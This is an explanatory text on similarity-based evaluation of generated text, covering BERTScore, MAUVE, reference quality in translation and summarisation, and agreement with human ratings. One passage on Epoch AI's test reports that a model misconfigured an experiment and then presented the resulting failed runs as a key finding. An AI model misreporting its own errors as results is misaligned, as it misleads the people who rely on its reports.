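Suppose a candidate has two tokens and the reference has three. The first reference token has cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 with the two candidate tokens, the second has 0.4 and 0.7, and the third has 0.5 and 0.4. The best matches for the reference tokens are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so recall, their average, is 0.70. The best matches for the candidate tokens are 0.9 and 0.7, so precision, their average, is 0.80, and F1 is 0.75. The third reference token has no close match in the candidate, which lowers recall but not precision.

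When there are several references, Zhang and colleagues score the candidate against each one and keep the highest score, which is the maximum rule again. They also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. Because raw scores fall in a narrow range, they suggest rescaling them with a baseline *b*, the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. A raw score *s* becomes (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), so with a baseline of 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking.

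BERTScore matches each token independently, so several candidate tokens can match the same reference token. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't cap the credit for repeated words, so any penalty for repetition has to come from recall. The matching also ignores token order, except as far as the encoder has built context into each token's vector. Zhang and colleagues tested how well metrics could tell true paraphrases from scrambled pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's F1 had an AUC of 0.685, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for metrics based on shared words or characters. Context therefore helps, but many reversals still pass as paraphrases.

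### Comparing whole collections

Open-ended writing has no single right answer, and a model can produce texts that are good individually but all alike. Some metrics therefore compare a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones. These metrics score the system rather than individual texts.

The best known is MAUVE, from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*. It combines two kinds of error. In the first, the model often writes things that people hardly ever write, such as "the time is the time is the time is". In the second, the model never writes things that people do write. MAUVE embeds both collections, sorts all the embeddings into clusters and counts the share of each collection in each cluster. This gives a human distribution *P* and a machine distribution *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is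 from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)}$$

Comparing *P* directly with *Q* fails if people write texts in some cluster that the model never reaches, because the formula then divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Pillutla and colleagues instead compare each distribution with a mixture of the two, $M_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. Every value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

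$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|M_\lambda)}\right)$$

Here *c* is a positive scaling constant, and MAUVE is the area under the curve. If there are two clusters, with half the human texts in each and all the machine texts in the first, then at λ = 0.5 the mixture has 75% of its weight in the first cluster and 25% in the second. The divergence from the mixture is 0.288 for the machine texts and 0.144 for the human texts, so with *c* = 5 the point on the curve is (0.24, 0.49). If the two distributions were identical, both divergences would be 0, the point would be (1, 1) and the area would be 1.

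MAUVE agreed better with human judgements than earlier metrics of this kind, and its developers attributed the improvement to their new divergence. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, showed that the improvement came mostly from the clusters. They compared eight systems, all versions of the language model GPT-2, using five divergences. Every divergence agreed better with human judgements when calculated over clusters of embeddings than over the probabilities of the texts themselves. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's own. Eight systems from one family are too few to establish which divergence is best, but the advantage of the clusters was consistent.

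To test what the clusters capture, they then took 5,000 human-written web texts, used half as the reference collection, and altered the other half. Shuffling the words or deleting common words such as "that" and "so" raised the divergence sharply. Swapping the first halves of different texts also raised it, so the clusters reflect coherence to some degree. But deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, less than cutting each text to a third of its length. Human text without articles scored better than the unaltered output of the largest GPT-2 model.

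Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to grammatical mistakes may help in practice. Good language models rarely make such mistakes, so a metric that ignores them can concentrate on coherence, where the models differ. They also warn that it makes the metric possible to game. Another test gives reason to doubt that embeddings mostly record a text's subject. Clusters learned from general web text predicted whether a review was positive, but predicted topic and author poorly. Only clusters learned from texts that differed mainly in topic or author predicted those well. The embeddings came from the last word of each text in GPT-2, which lacks the contrastive training that teaches most encoders to group texts by subject. What a cluster contains therefore depends on the encoder and the texts used for clustering.

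A single number also can't show which kind of error a system makes. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with news articles. The reference collection covered world news and sport. One simulated system wrote only world news, and another wrote equally about world news, sport, business and technology. The first lacked variety and the second strayed off topic, but their MAUVE scores were almost the same.

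Their alternative comes from image generation, where Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, introduced it. The program draws a ball around each reference *r*, with a radius $\rho_k(r)$ equal to the distance to its *k*th nearest fellow reference. Precision is the share of machine-generated examples that fall inside at least one ball. For a generated collection *G*,

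$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\|x-r\|\le\rho_k(r)\text{ for some }r\in\mathcal{R}\,\right]$$

The symbol **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Recall swaps the two collections, drawing the balls around the generated examples and counting the references inside them. BERTScore's precision and recall are different quantities.

The more isolated a reference is, the larger its ball, so a candidate can fall inside one while being far from any human text. In the example with four references and *k* = 1, the references at 0°, 10° and 20° each have a ball that reaches 10° to either side. The reference at 90° is 70° from its nearest neighbour, so its ball covers everything between 20° and 90°. Candidates A, B and C all fall inside at least one ball, which gives a perfect precision of 1, even though C is 30° from the nearest human text.

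This does little harm over thousands of examples, because few of them land in the sparse regions. *Rarity Score* (2022) also notes that precision and recall are designed for sets and are hard to apply to a single output. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried to adapt them with a "realism score", the largest ratio of a ball's radius to the candidate's distance from its centre. In the example, A scores 2.0, C scores 1.7 and B scores 13, entirely because B is close to an isolated reference. They warn of such "wildly inaccurate" results and discard the half of the balls with the largest radii. Without the ball around 90°, A still scores 2.0, but C falls to 0.34 and B falls to 0.16, the lowest of the three. Discarding the largest balls assumes that isolated references are unreliable.

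Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the method to text with 4,000 samples from each side and *k* = 4. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than the same models before instruction training, which fits the common impression that they write well but repetitively. The evidence that precision tracks quality is weaker, because it rests on ratings by GPT-3.5 rather than by people. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), from MAUVE's own developers, reported results that looked plainly wrong when it varied how far a model could stray from its most likely next words. Earlier work suggested that moderate restriction gives the most human-like text and no restriction the most diverse, but precision and recall gave the opposite result. Hubness may contribute to such errors. Salvy and colleagues built two sets of artificial points that do not overlap, and in high dimensions every standard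 metric of this type still reported some overlap.

### Grokipedia scored against Wikipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis used similarity to find out how much of Grokipedia was derived from Wikipedia. They matched the articles by title and split both versions into 250-token chunks that overlapped by 100 tokens. They embedded the chunks with EmbeddingGemma, a small encoder from Google, compared every chunk of one version with every chunk of the other, and used the closest matches.

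The procedure resembles BERTScore with chunks in place of tokens, so the score depends on which article's chunks are averaged. Suppose Grokipedia copied a Wikipedia article of ten chunks and added ten new ones, each with a similarity of 0.6 to its best match in the Wikipedia article. Averaging over Wikipedia's chunks would give 1, and averaging over Grokipedia's would give 0.8. Triedman and Mantzarlis don't make clear which average they used, and about 96% of Grokipedia's articles had at least as many chunks as their Wikipedia counterparts. Either way, moving a section doesn't lower the score, because its chunks can still be matched with chunks elsewhere in the other article.

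Pages with Wikipedia's open-licence notice made up 56% of the total and had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, and their scores had two peaks, the higher of which may come from shorter articles. Similarity was highest in the introductions and fell steadily further down the page. These figures are good evidence that text was derived from Wikipedia, although the notice was an unreliable guide to individual pages. For example, the power station article with the copied error had no notice, while the entry on Ellen David had one despite its low similarity.

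Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, nevertheless treat every page with the notice as an unchanged copy. An average of 0.90 does not fit that, since identical chunks would score 1, and Triedman and Mantzarlis report that these pages had public logs of Grok's edits. Hadad and colleagues' analysis of the texts is more informative. They mapped the actors in each article and their relations, and found this structure largely the same in both encyclopedias. The language of the opening sections differed more, including the use of praise and conflict-related words on some topics.

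Triedman and Mantzarlis needed a separate measure to judge sourcing. Among pages without the notice, 11.7% of Grokipedia articles cite a blacklisted source, against 0.9% of Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia has about twice as many citations, which may explain part of the gap. But blacklisted sources also make up a larger share of all citations on Grokipedia, 0.1% against 0.04% on Wikipedia. Ratings from outside Wikipedia showed worse sourcing on Grokipedia too, though neither list covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite.

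They also ran a random sample of 30,000 articles through a model that predicts how Wikipedia's editors would grade them. Grokipedia had rewritten the best articles most often, and these had much lower similarity scores. Short, undeveloped articles were more likely to carry the notice and had higher scores. Anyone who graded articles by their similarity to Wikipedia would therefore tend to rate a close copy of a poor article above a rewrite of an excellent one.

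## How good the human references are

Similarity scoring gives the highest scores to text that most resembles the human-written reference, even when that reference is a poor Wikipedia article. Whether the reference deserves this status depends on whether it is correct, whether it is the best text available, and whether it is the only good answer. An accurate human summary may be clumsier than a machine's, and even when the human summary is excellent, others can be equally good in different words.

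The evidence on mistakes and rankings is strongest for translation. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), annotators grade human translations alongside machine ones, in the same way. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) gathered these annotations for 2022 to 2024, which cover human references in nine campaigns, each for one language pair in one year.

### Mistakes in the references

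WMT's annotators mark every error they find in a segment, which is usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and judge how serious it is. Under their scheme, MQM, a major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor one adds 1 and a small punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment that fails to translate the source at all gets 25. A segment with one major and two minor errors gets 7, and lower scores are better.

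The share of reference segments with at least one error ranged from 18.6% (English to Spanish, 2024) to 86.7% (Chinese to English, 2023), and it was above 40% in five of the nine campaigns. Kim and colleagues caution that the spread reflects annotation habits as much as quality, since the two campaigns with the highest shares also had the most errors in the machine translations. In one of those two, English to Chinese in 2022, three people annotated each segment, while the other campaigns used one. The reported share for that campaign, 86%, is what would result if each of the three had independently marked an error in 48% of segments.

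Most of the errors are minor. Typos and punctuation slips were the most common errors Kim and colleagues counted, at about 143 per thousand segments, and only 1% of them were major. Additions that the source doesn't support were much rarer, at about 22 per thousand, but half were major. Words left in the source language were about as common as additions, and a quarter of those were major. Three campaigns had a separate category for wrong names, which made up 2.6%, 7.4% and 14.7% of the errors in the references. A segment with a wrong name nearly always had just one.

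Unlike a typo, a wrong name or an invented clause makes a reference unusable as a standard, because a candidate that gets the passage right will differ from the reference at that point.

### What a faulty reference does to the score

Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged references to see how metric scores would change. They started with German, Chinese and Korean translations of 705 English segments, which people had already corrected, and created up to seven damaged versions of each translation. They used simple rules for most of the damage and the language model GPT-5.5 to write the negations and replacement names. Native speakers who compared a sample of the damaged translations with the originals preferred the originals 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

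Each metric scored the same candidate twice, once against the clean reference and once against the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of segments in which the damaged reference produced the higher score. For candidates $x_i$, clean references $r_i$, damaged references $\tilde r_i$ and a metric *s*, it is

$$\nu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,s(x_i,r_i)<s(x_i,\tilde r_i)\,\right]$$

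If 5 candidates in 100 score higher against the damaged reference, the violation rate is 0.05. The table gives this rate for BERTScore and for xCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained on human judgements of translations. It also gives the average drop in BERTScore.

| Damage to the reference | BERTScore violation rate | Average fall in BERTScore | xCOMET violation rate | MetricX violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
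| Scrambled or missing characters | 0.00 | 0.094 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Words left in the source language | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Translation into a different language | 0.00 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Neighbouring segment used instead | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 | 0.023 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Meaning negated | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names swapped | 0.95 | −0.037 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

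Apart from the last row, BERTScore almost always gave the candidate a lower score when the reference was damaged. But how far the score fell had little to do with how serious the damage was. Negating the reference lowered the score by 0.011, while scrambling characters lowered it by 0.094. Even the lightest scrambling, which affected 30% of the reference, lowered it by 0.068, slightly more than replacing the whole reference with a neighbouring segment did.

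A faulty reference can do harm even when the violation rate is low. Kim and colleagues argue that a metric should ignore typos in a reference, but any fall in the score counts as a pass when the violation rate is calculated. A metric can therefore pass while an unchanged candidate loses points because of typos in the reference.

The result for swapped names is the most striking in the study but also the least reliable. BERTScore was higher with the wrong names in the reference in 95% of segments, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the metric gives higher scores for the error. The swapped names alone are unlikely to explain this. If the candidate has the right name, changing the name in the reference removes a match, so the score should fall. Yet chrF, a metric that counts shared strings of characters on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 43 points on average. If the swaps caused the rise, scores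 should have risen most in the segments with the most swapped names, but both metrics rose most in those with the fewest.

In one of the study's examples, the English sentence says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge and contains no names. The damaged German reference adds the surname Weber and also rewords most of the sentence. If other references changed in the same way, many of them probably ended up closer to the candidate's wording for reasons unrelated to names.

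On that reading, the 95% shows that BERTScore can rank a reference with similar wording and a wrong name above one with different wording and the right name. It doesn't show that a wrong name raises the score. This fits Frias's finding that shared wording can outweigh a reversed instruction. Kim and colleagues also say that no metric detects swapped names. That is too strong for xCOMET and MetricX, which ranked the damaged reference higher in only about a quarter of segments.

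Damaged references affected the ranking of systems less than the scores of single segments, and developers often care more about the ranking. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, which form 36 pairs, with clean and with damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two pairs switched order, presumably because a typo in the reference hurts every system's score about equally. With swapped names, BERTScore reversed five to seven pairs, though the doubt about wording applies here too. xCOMET and MetricX reversed three or four pairs when the reference was in a different language. They often gave such references nearly full credit, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the multilingual models these metrics are built on.

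Deliberately introduced errors may not resemble real mistakes, so Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of naturally occurring ones. WMT's 2024 English–German campaign has two human translations of each segment. They treated one as the candidate and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments in which annotators found no errors in the candidate. The candidate's average chrF was 59.9 where annotators found no errors in the reference either, and 52.2 where they found some.

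It is not clear that the faulty references caused that drop. COMETKiwi, a metric that doesn't use references, fell more than chrF relative to the spread of its scores, so the two groups of segments evidently differed in difficulty as well. Kim and colleagues put more weight on chrF's correlation with human scores, which went from 0.14 to −0.16. It is unclear what this correlation measures, because a candidate with no marked errors should have the same human score in every segment.

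The scores are of limited use for spotting a bad reference. Kim and colleagues combined xCOMET with COMETKiwi, a reference-free counterpart that reads only the source and the candidate. Averaging the two scores can't change the violation rate, because the reference-free score is the same in both conditions. Taking the lower score cut the rate for lightly swapped names from 0.38 to 0.21, but mainly by discarding the reference, since the reference-free score was lower in 55% to 80% of segments. A large gap between the two scores was good at identifying references that contained untranslated words or belonged to another segment (AUC 0.85 to 0.88), but it identified swapped names only about as well as guessing (AUC 0.52).

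### Whether the human version is the best one

A reference with mistakes may still be the best standard available if every alternative has more. This was usually true of translation in 2022 and 2023, when a human reference ranked first in five of the six WMT campaigns in which annotators graded one. In 2024, a human reference ranked first in none of the three such campaigns. The table gives MQM points per segment, where lower is better. Two campaigns had two human references.

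| Campaign | Human reference | Best machine | Rank of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 English–German | 3.09 | 3.81 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 4.86 | 2.10 | 12th of 16 |
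| 2024 English–German | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 0.55 | 0.12 | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 1.38 | 1.25 | 2nd of 15 |

Scores from different campaigns aren't comparable, because the annotators, guidelines and texts changed, but each rank comes from a single campaign. The machines' lead in 2024 was sometimes small. In Japanese–Chinese it was 0.13 points, or about one minor error in every eight segments. With one annotator per segment and more than a dozen systems competing for the top place, a lead that small could be luck. The English–Spanish result is less likely to be luck, because GPT-4 scored 0.12 against the translator's 0.55 and six other systems also beat the reference.

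The references are whatever particular translators delivered for a test set, and their quality varies. In 2022, one of the two German references came first and the other third. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 came 12th, while references in the other campaigns still led. These rankings therefore don't show that machines have overtaken the best human translators. But a similarity score compares the candidate only with the existing reference, so a system that improves on that reference scores lower than a copy of it.

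A smaller experiment on summaries had a similar result. For *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired three master's students in computational linguistics to rate summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, such as news. Each document had five summaries written by people and four by language models. The students read them unlabeled and in shuffled order, graded each from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and picked the best and worst of the nine.

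| Writer | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People (average of five) | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

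Students picked the best of nine summaries of each document, five of them written by people. Random picking would have chosen each summary 11% of the time. A typical human summary was chosen slightly less often than that, and Claude's was chosen clearly more often. One of the five human summaries was picked in about 45% of cases, so the best summary was often a human one, but a dataset with only one human summary per document will often not include it. On the 1-to-5 grades, the differences were mostly small compared with the spread among individual summaries, though the human summaries were more faithful to the source than those of the two small models. The language models in this test date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

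In other kinds of work, humans still do better than models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

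In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. Work at the 65% level still counts as a failure, they write, because Epoch would reject it or send it back if it came from an employee. The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

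The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with this mistake could still have an embedding close to that of a sound report on the same experiment.

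Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the top two on its own index of AI capabilities. Again, none met the standard for employees.

Epoch's test uses a list of what the organisation expects from staff as its standard, whereas the students blindly rated summaries that particular people had written. The test also covers only one employer's work. Still, it suggests that good research reports by experienced staff are better than what most models produce, so they set a high standard when used as references. WMT's 2024 reference translations are often worse than the best systems' translations.

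### Texts with many good versions

Even a flawless reference is only one of many possible answers. Casola and colleagues measured how much human summaries of the same text differ in three collections. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, GUMSum has the 48 documents from the blind test with five summaries each, and DUC2004 has 489 news documents, mostly with four very short summaries each.

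Human summaries of the same text scored low when compared with each other. One of the metrics was a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. Since people can write good summaries, these scores suggest that resemblance to a human summary is a poor measure of quality.

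The scores also depended heavily on who had written the summary. Casola and colleagues compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summaries of each SummEval article. On a version of ROUGE that counts shared single words, the gap averaged about 35 points. For machine summaries, it averaged less than 20 points, and it was much smaller still among recent language models. The sets of references differ slightly, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But scores evidently varied more between people summarising the same article than between the systems that such scores are supposed to compare.

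The GUMSum summaries resembled one another more than those in the other two collections, and Casola and colleagues suspect this is because of GUMSum's strict writing guidelines. Across the collections, human summaries were fairly similar in grammatical structure but less similar in wording and meaning, as measured by embeddings. Machine summaries varied less than human ones, so a developer who fills gaps in a reference set with generated text may get more references without covering many more of the ways people write.

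Swapping one reference for another can therefore change which system wins, even if both references are excellent. In the earlier example with angles, A (at 15°) ranks first, C (at 50°) second and B (at 85°) last when the only reference is the one at 0°. The order reverses when the only reference is the one at 90°.

To see how often this happens with real summaries, Casola and colleagues drew references at random from those available for each text, ranked all the systems, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With one reference per text, as in most summary datasets, BLEU and ROUGE rankings each agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next, and some pairs of rankings had a negative τ. Two research groups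 with different but equally plausible references could reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. This matters because 79% of the recent conference papers on summarization that Casola and colleagues surveyed used ROUGE, and 44% used BERTScore.

Metrics based on meaning gave more stable rankings than those that count shared words. This is an advantage of embeddings, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a metric that ignored the references and ranked systems by summary length would give the same order every time.

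## How well similarity scores agree with human judgement

Researchers validate a metric's scores by having people rate the same texts and calculating how well the two sets of numbers agree.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $x_i$ is the human rating of text *i*, $y_i$ is its score, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

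Suppose people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the metric gives them 0.80, 0.86, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.88. The Pearson correlation is 0.82. Spearman's ρ, which applies the same formula to the ranks, is 0.80. The metric orders eight of the ten possible pairs as people do and reverses the other two, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs ordered as people order them, here 80%. Researchers used this measure to check BLEU for use in BLEUBERI, a method of training models on references. All four figures describe the same data, so a Kendall's τ of 0.6 is not necessarily worse than a Pearson correlation of 0.8. Guessing would give about 0 on the first three measures and 50% on the last.

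Researchers can measure agreement between similarity scores and human ratings on single texts, or they can average each system's scores and ratings first and measure agreement across systems. Agreement is usually higher across systems than on single texts because averaging cancels much of the random error. Oliva and colleagues note that the developers of BLEU and ROUGE first validated them only on whole systems. That is enough for ranking systems, but a developer who filters training documents or rewards a model's outputs relies on the scores of single texts.

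It also matters whether people rated similarity or quality. Similarity raters judge how close two texts are in meaning, while quality raters judge how well one text serves its purpose. A candidate that copies a wrong date from its reference deserves full marks for similarity but not for quality. Agreement with similarity ratings shows that the encoder and the comparison rule work as intended, but only agreement with quality ratings tests whether closeness to the reference is a good proxy for quality.

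### Ratings of similarity

Embedding similarity correlates well with human ratings of ordinary sentence pairs. In *Neural Embeddings for Text*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022) tested several encoders on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.83 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.86 for the much larger SGPT-5.8B. The benchmark is fairly easy because its pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, so an encoder can separate many of them by subject.

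Agreement can be much lower when all the texts have the same subject. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether a language model's feedback on a student essay matched the instructor's. They split the feedback into separate points, and two graduate students rated 120 pairs of points from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent). Both points in a pair were about the same essay paragraph. Under the rating guidelines, "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" get a 4, although they have no words in common. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" get a 0.

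The Pearson correlation with the average of the two students' ratings was below 0.1 for BLEU and another metric based on shared strings. It was below 0.3 for BERTScore and for encoders from the MiniLM and MPNet families, although encoders from both families exceed 0.8 on the ordinary sentence pairs. The best embedding result was 0.67, for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues got this result only after adding a prefix to each text that described it as feedback on a student's paragraph. The prefix was the same for both texts, so it gave no information about how they differed, yet they report that the correlation depended heavily on this kind of context. If they chose the prefix by trying several on the same 120 pairs, 0.67 is somewhat optimistic. Even if they didn't, a sample of this size leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.1 on either side.

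The two students' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with each other. The best language model, given the full guidelines, had a correlation of 0.81 with the students' average rating. That average contains less random error than one student's ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model outperformed the students. If the students' errors were independent, a perfect scorer would have reached about 0.93. The small GPT-5 nano reached only 0.60, so not every language model beat the embeddings.

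In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 5,164 comments that four automatic tools wrote on proposed changes to software. Each had a reference, a human reviewer's comment on the same code, and three of the researchers graded every machine comment from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 5 (identical to it). They describe the grades as measuring quality, but the criteria measure similarity. The graders assumed that the reference was correct and did not assess the code, so a comment that pointed out a bug the reviewer had missed would have received a 1.

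Embeddings agreed with the grades better than word overlap did on this task, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38 for text-embedding-3-large and 0.22 for BLEU. In one case, a human reviewer had written just "swallow?", a complaint about code that silently ignores an error. A tool's comment, "stringbuilder?", was unrelated, but BLEU gave it about 71 out of 100, apparently because both comments end in a question mark. The cosine similarity between the two comments' embeddings was only 0.22. The choice of encoder also mattered. CodeBERT, which was designed for programming, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the grades.

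A correlation of 0.38 is better than it looks, because 91% of the comments received the lowest grade. Cosine similarities almost never tie, so they can't reproduce thousands of equal grades. Even if cosine similarity ranked every comment with a higher grade above every comment with a lower one, its Spearman correlation with these grades would be only about 0.50. Jiang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to grade the comments, and its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ones. But ChatGPT used the same five grades as the people, so its correlation could have reached 1.

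Cosine similarity was still poor at finding the few good comments. When Jiang and colleagues converted it into grades from 1 to 5, only 8% of the comments it placed in grade 4 belonged there. It assigned the correct grade to 67% of all comments, whereas giving every comment a 1 would have been correct for 91%.

### Ratings of quality

Vasilyev and Bohannon also tested their encoders on the 1,700 machine-written news summaries in SummEval, which three experts had graded. The table gives Spearman correlations for the two encoders that did well on sentence pairs. The first column of figures is for similarity ratings, and the other four are for quality ratings.

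| Encoder | Similarity of sentences | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| SGPT-5.8B | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The SummEval cosine similarities appear to compare each summary with its source article rather than with a human-written summary, so the low correlations are only indirect evidence about scoring against references. They do show that an encoder's similarity scores can closely match human judgements of whether two sentences mean the same thing but reflect little of what makes a summary read well. The correlations are highest for relevance, the quality that depends most on subject matter.

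Palani and Setlur (2026) provide a more direct test in *LEXARA-RF*, a study of assistants that answer questions about data with a chart and a written explanation. Two experts had rated the quality of 120 answers on each of 13 dimensions, such as whether the figures were correct and whether the explanation was coherent. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE and 0.46 for BERTScore. Any reference answers the experts saw may have influenced their ratings.

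BERTScore therefore reflected quality to some extent, and considerably better than word overlap did. It was at a disadvantage because it compared only the written explanations, while eight of the 13 dimensions concerned the chart. Palani and Setlur built 13 checks that use no reference answer, one for each dimension, and these had a median correlation of 0.60. The most accurate checks recalculated results from the data and had correlations of 0.68 to 0.74. The checks in which a language model judged insight and coherence reached only 0.42 to 0.52, about the same as BERTScore's overall figure.

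### The summaries that readers preferred

A correlation of 0.46 is weak but positive. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that metrics ranked three news summarisers in nearly the opposite order to readers. BRIO was among the best specialised summarisers of the time, and its developers had trained it on large collections of articles with reference summaries. T0 was a general model whose training included some of the same collections. The third was a version of GPT-3 that, as far as they knew, had not been trained on those collections and received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences.

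Goyal and colleagues took 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC and recruited 60 readers for each outlet. Three readers saw each article with all three summaries and picked the best and the worst. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good summary and asked readers to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web. About 30% of BRIO's outputs on BBC articles were obvious failures, and the researchers replaced these with other attempts, which should have helped BRIO.

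To see whether metrics agreed with the readers, they ran the systems on 500 older articles from each of several standard collections that had reference summaries. The table compares the readers' choices with the metric scores for the matching collection. The ROUGE scores use the version based on the longest shared sequence and range from 0 to 100. The percentages add up to more than 100 because readers could choose several summaries.

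| System | Picked as best, CNN | Picked as best, BBC | ROUGE, CNN | ROUGE, BBC | BERTScore, CNN | BERTScore, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 | 0.864 | 0.901 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 | 0.859 | 0.896 |

Readers ranked GPT-3 first for both outlets, but it scored lowest on both metrics and on MoverScore, another embedding-based metric. Earlier research had suggested that a difference of five or more ROUGE points usually matched human preferences, but here readers preferred the lower-scoring system despite differences of 7 and 20 points.

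This is probably because BRIO had learned to write like the references. The CNN references were the bullet points published alongside each article, and the BBC references were the articles' opening sentences. T0's results support this explanation, since it scored higher than GPT-3 on the three collections it had been trained on and lower on the fourth, which it had not. The similarity scores therefore partly measured whether a system had been trained on texts like the references.

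Two caveats apply, though neither explains why GPT-3, the readers' clear favourite, came last on the metrics. The summaries that readers judged and the summaries that were scored came from different articles, so the study doesn't show that any particular summary was popular with readers and scored badly. All three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, so its lead was a majority preference among people with varied tastes.

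Metrics that score summaries without a reference also failed to reproduce the readers' rankings across both outlets. Goyal and colleagues point out that some of these metrics were trained with reference summaries as examples of good ones, so references may still influence their scores. Others had been tested only on the older kind of system.

### What better references change

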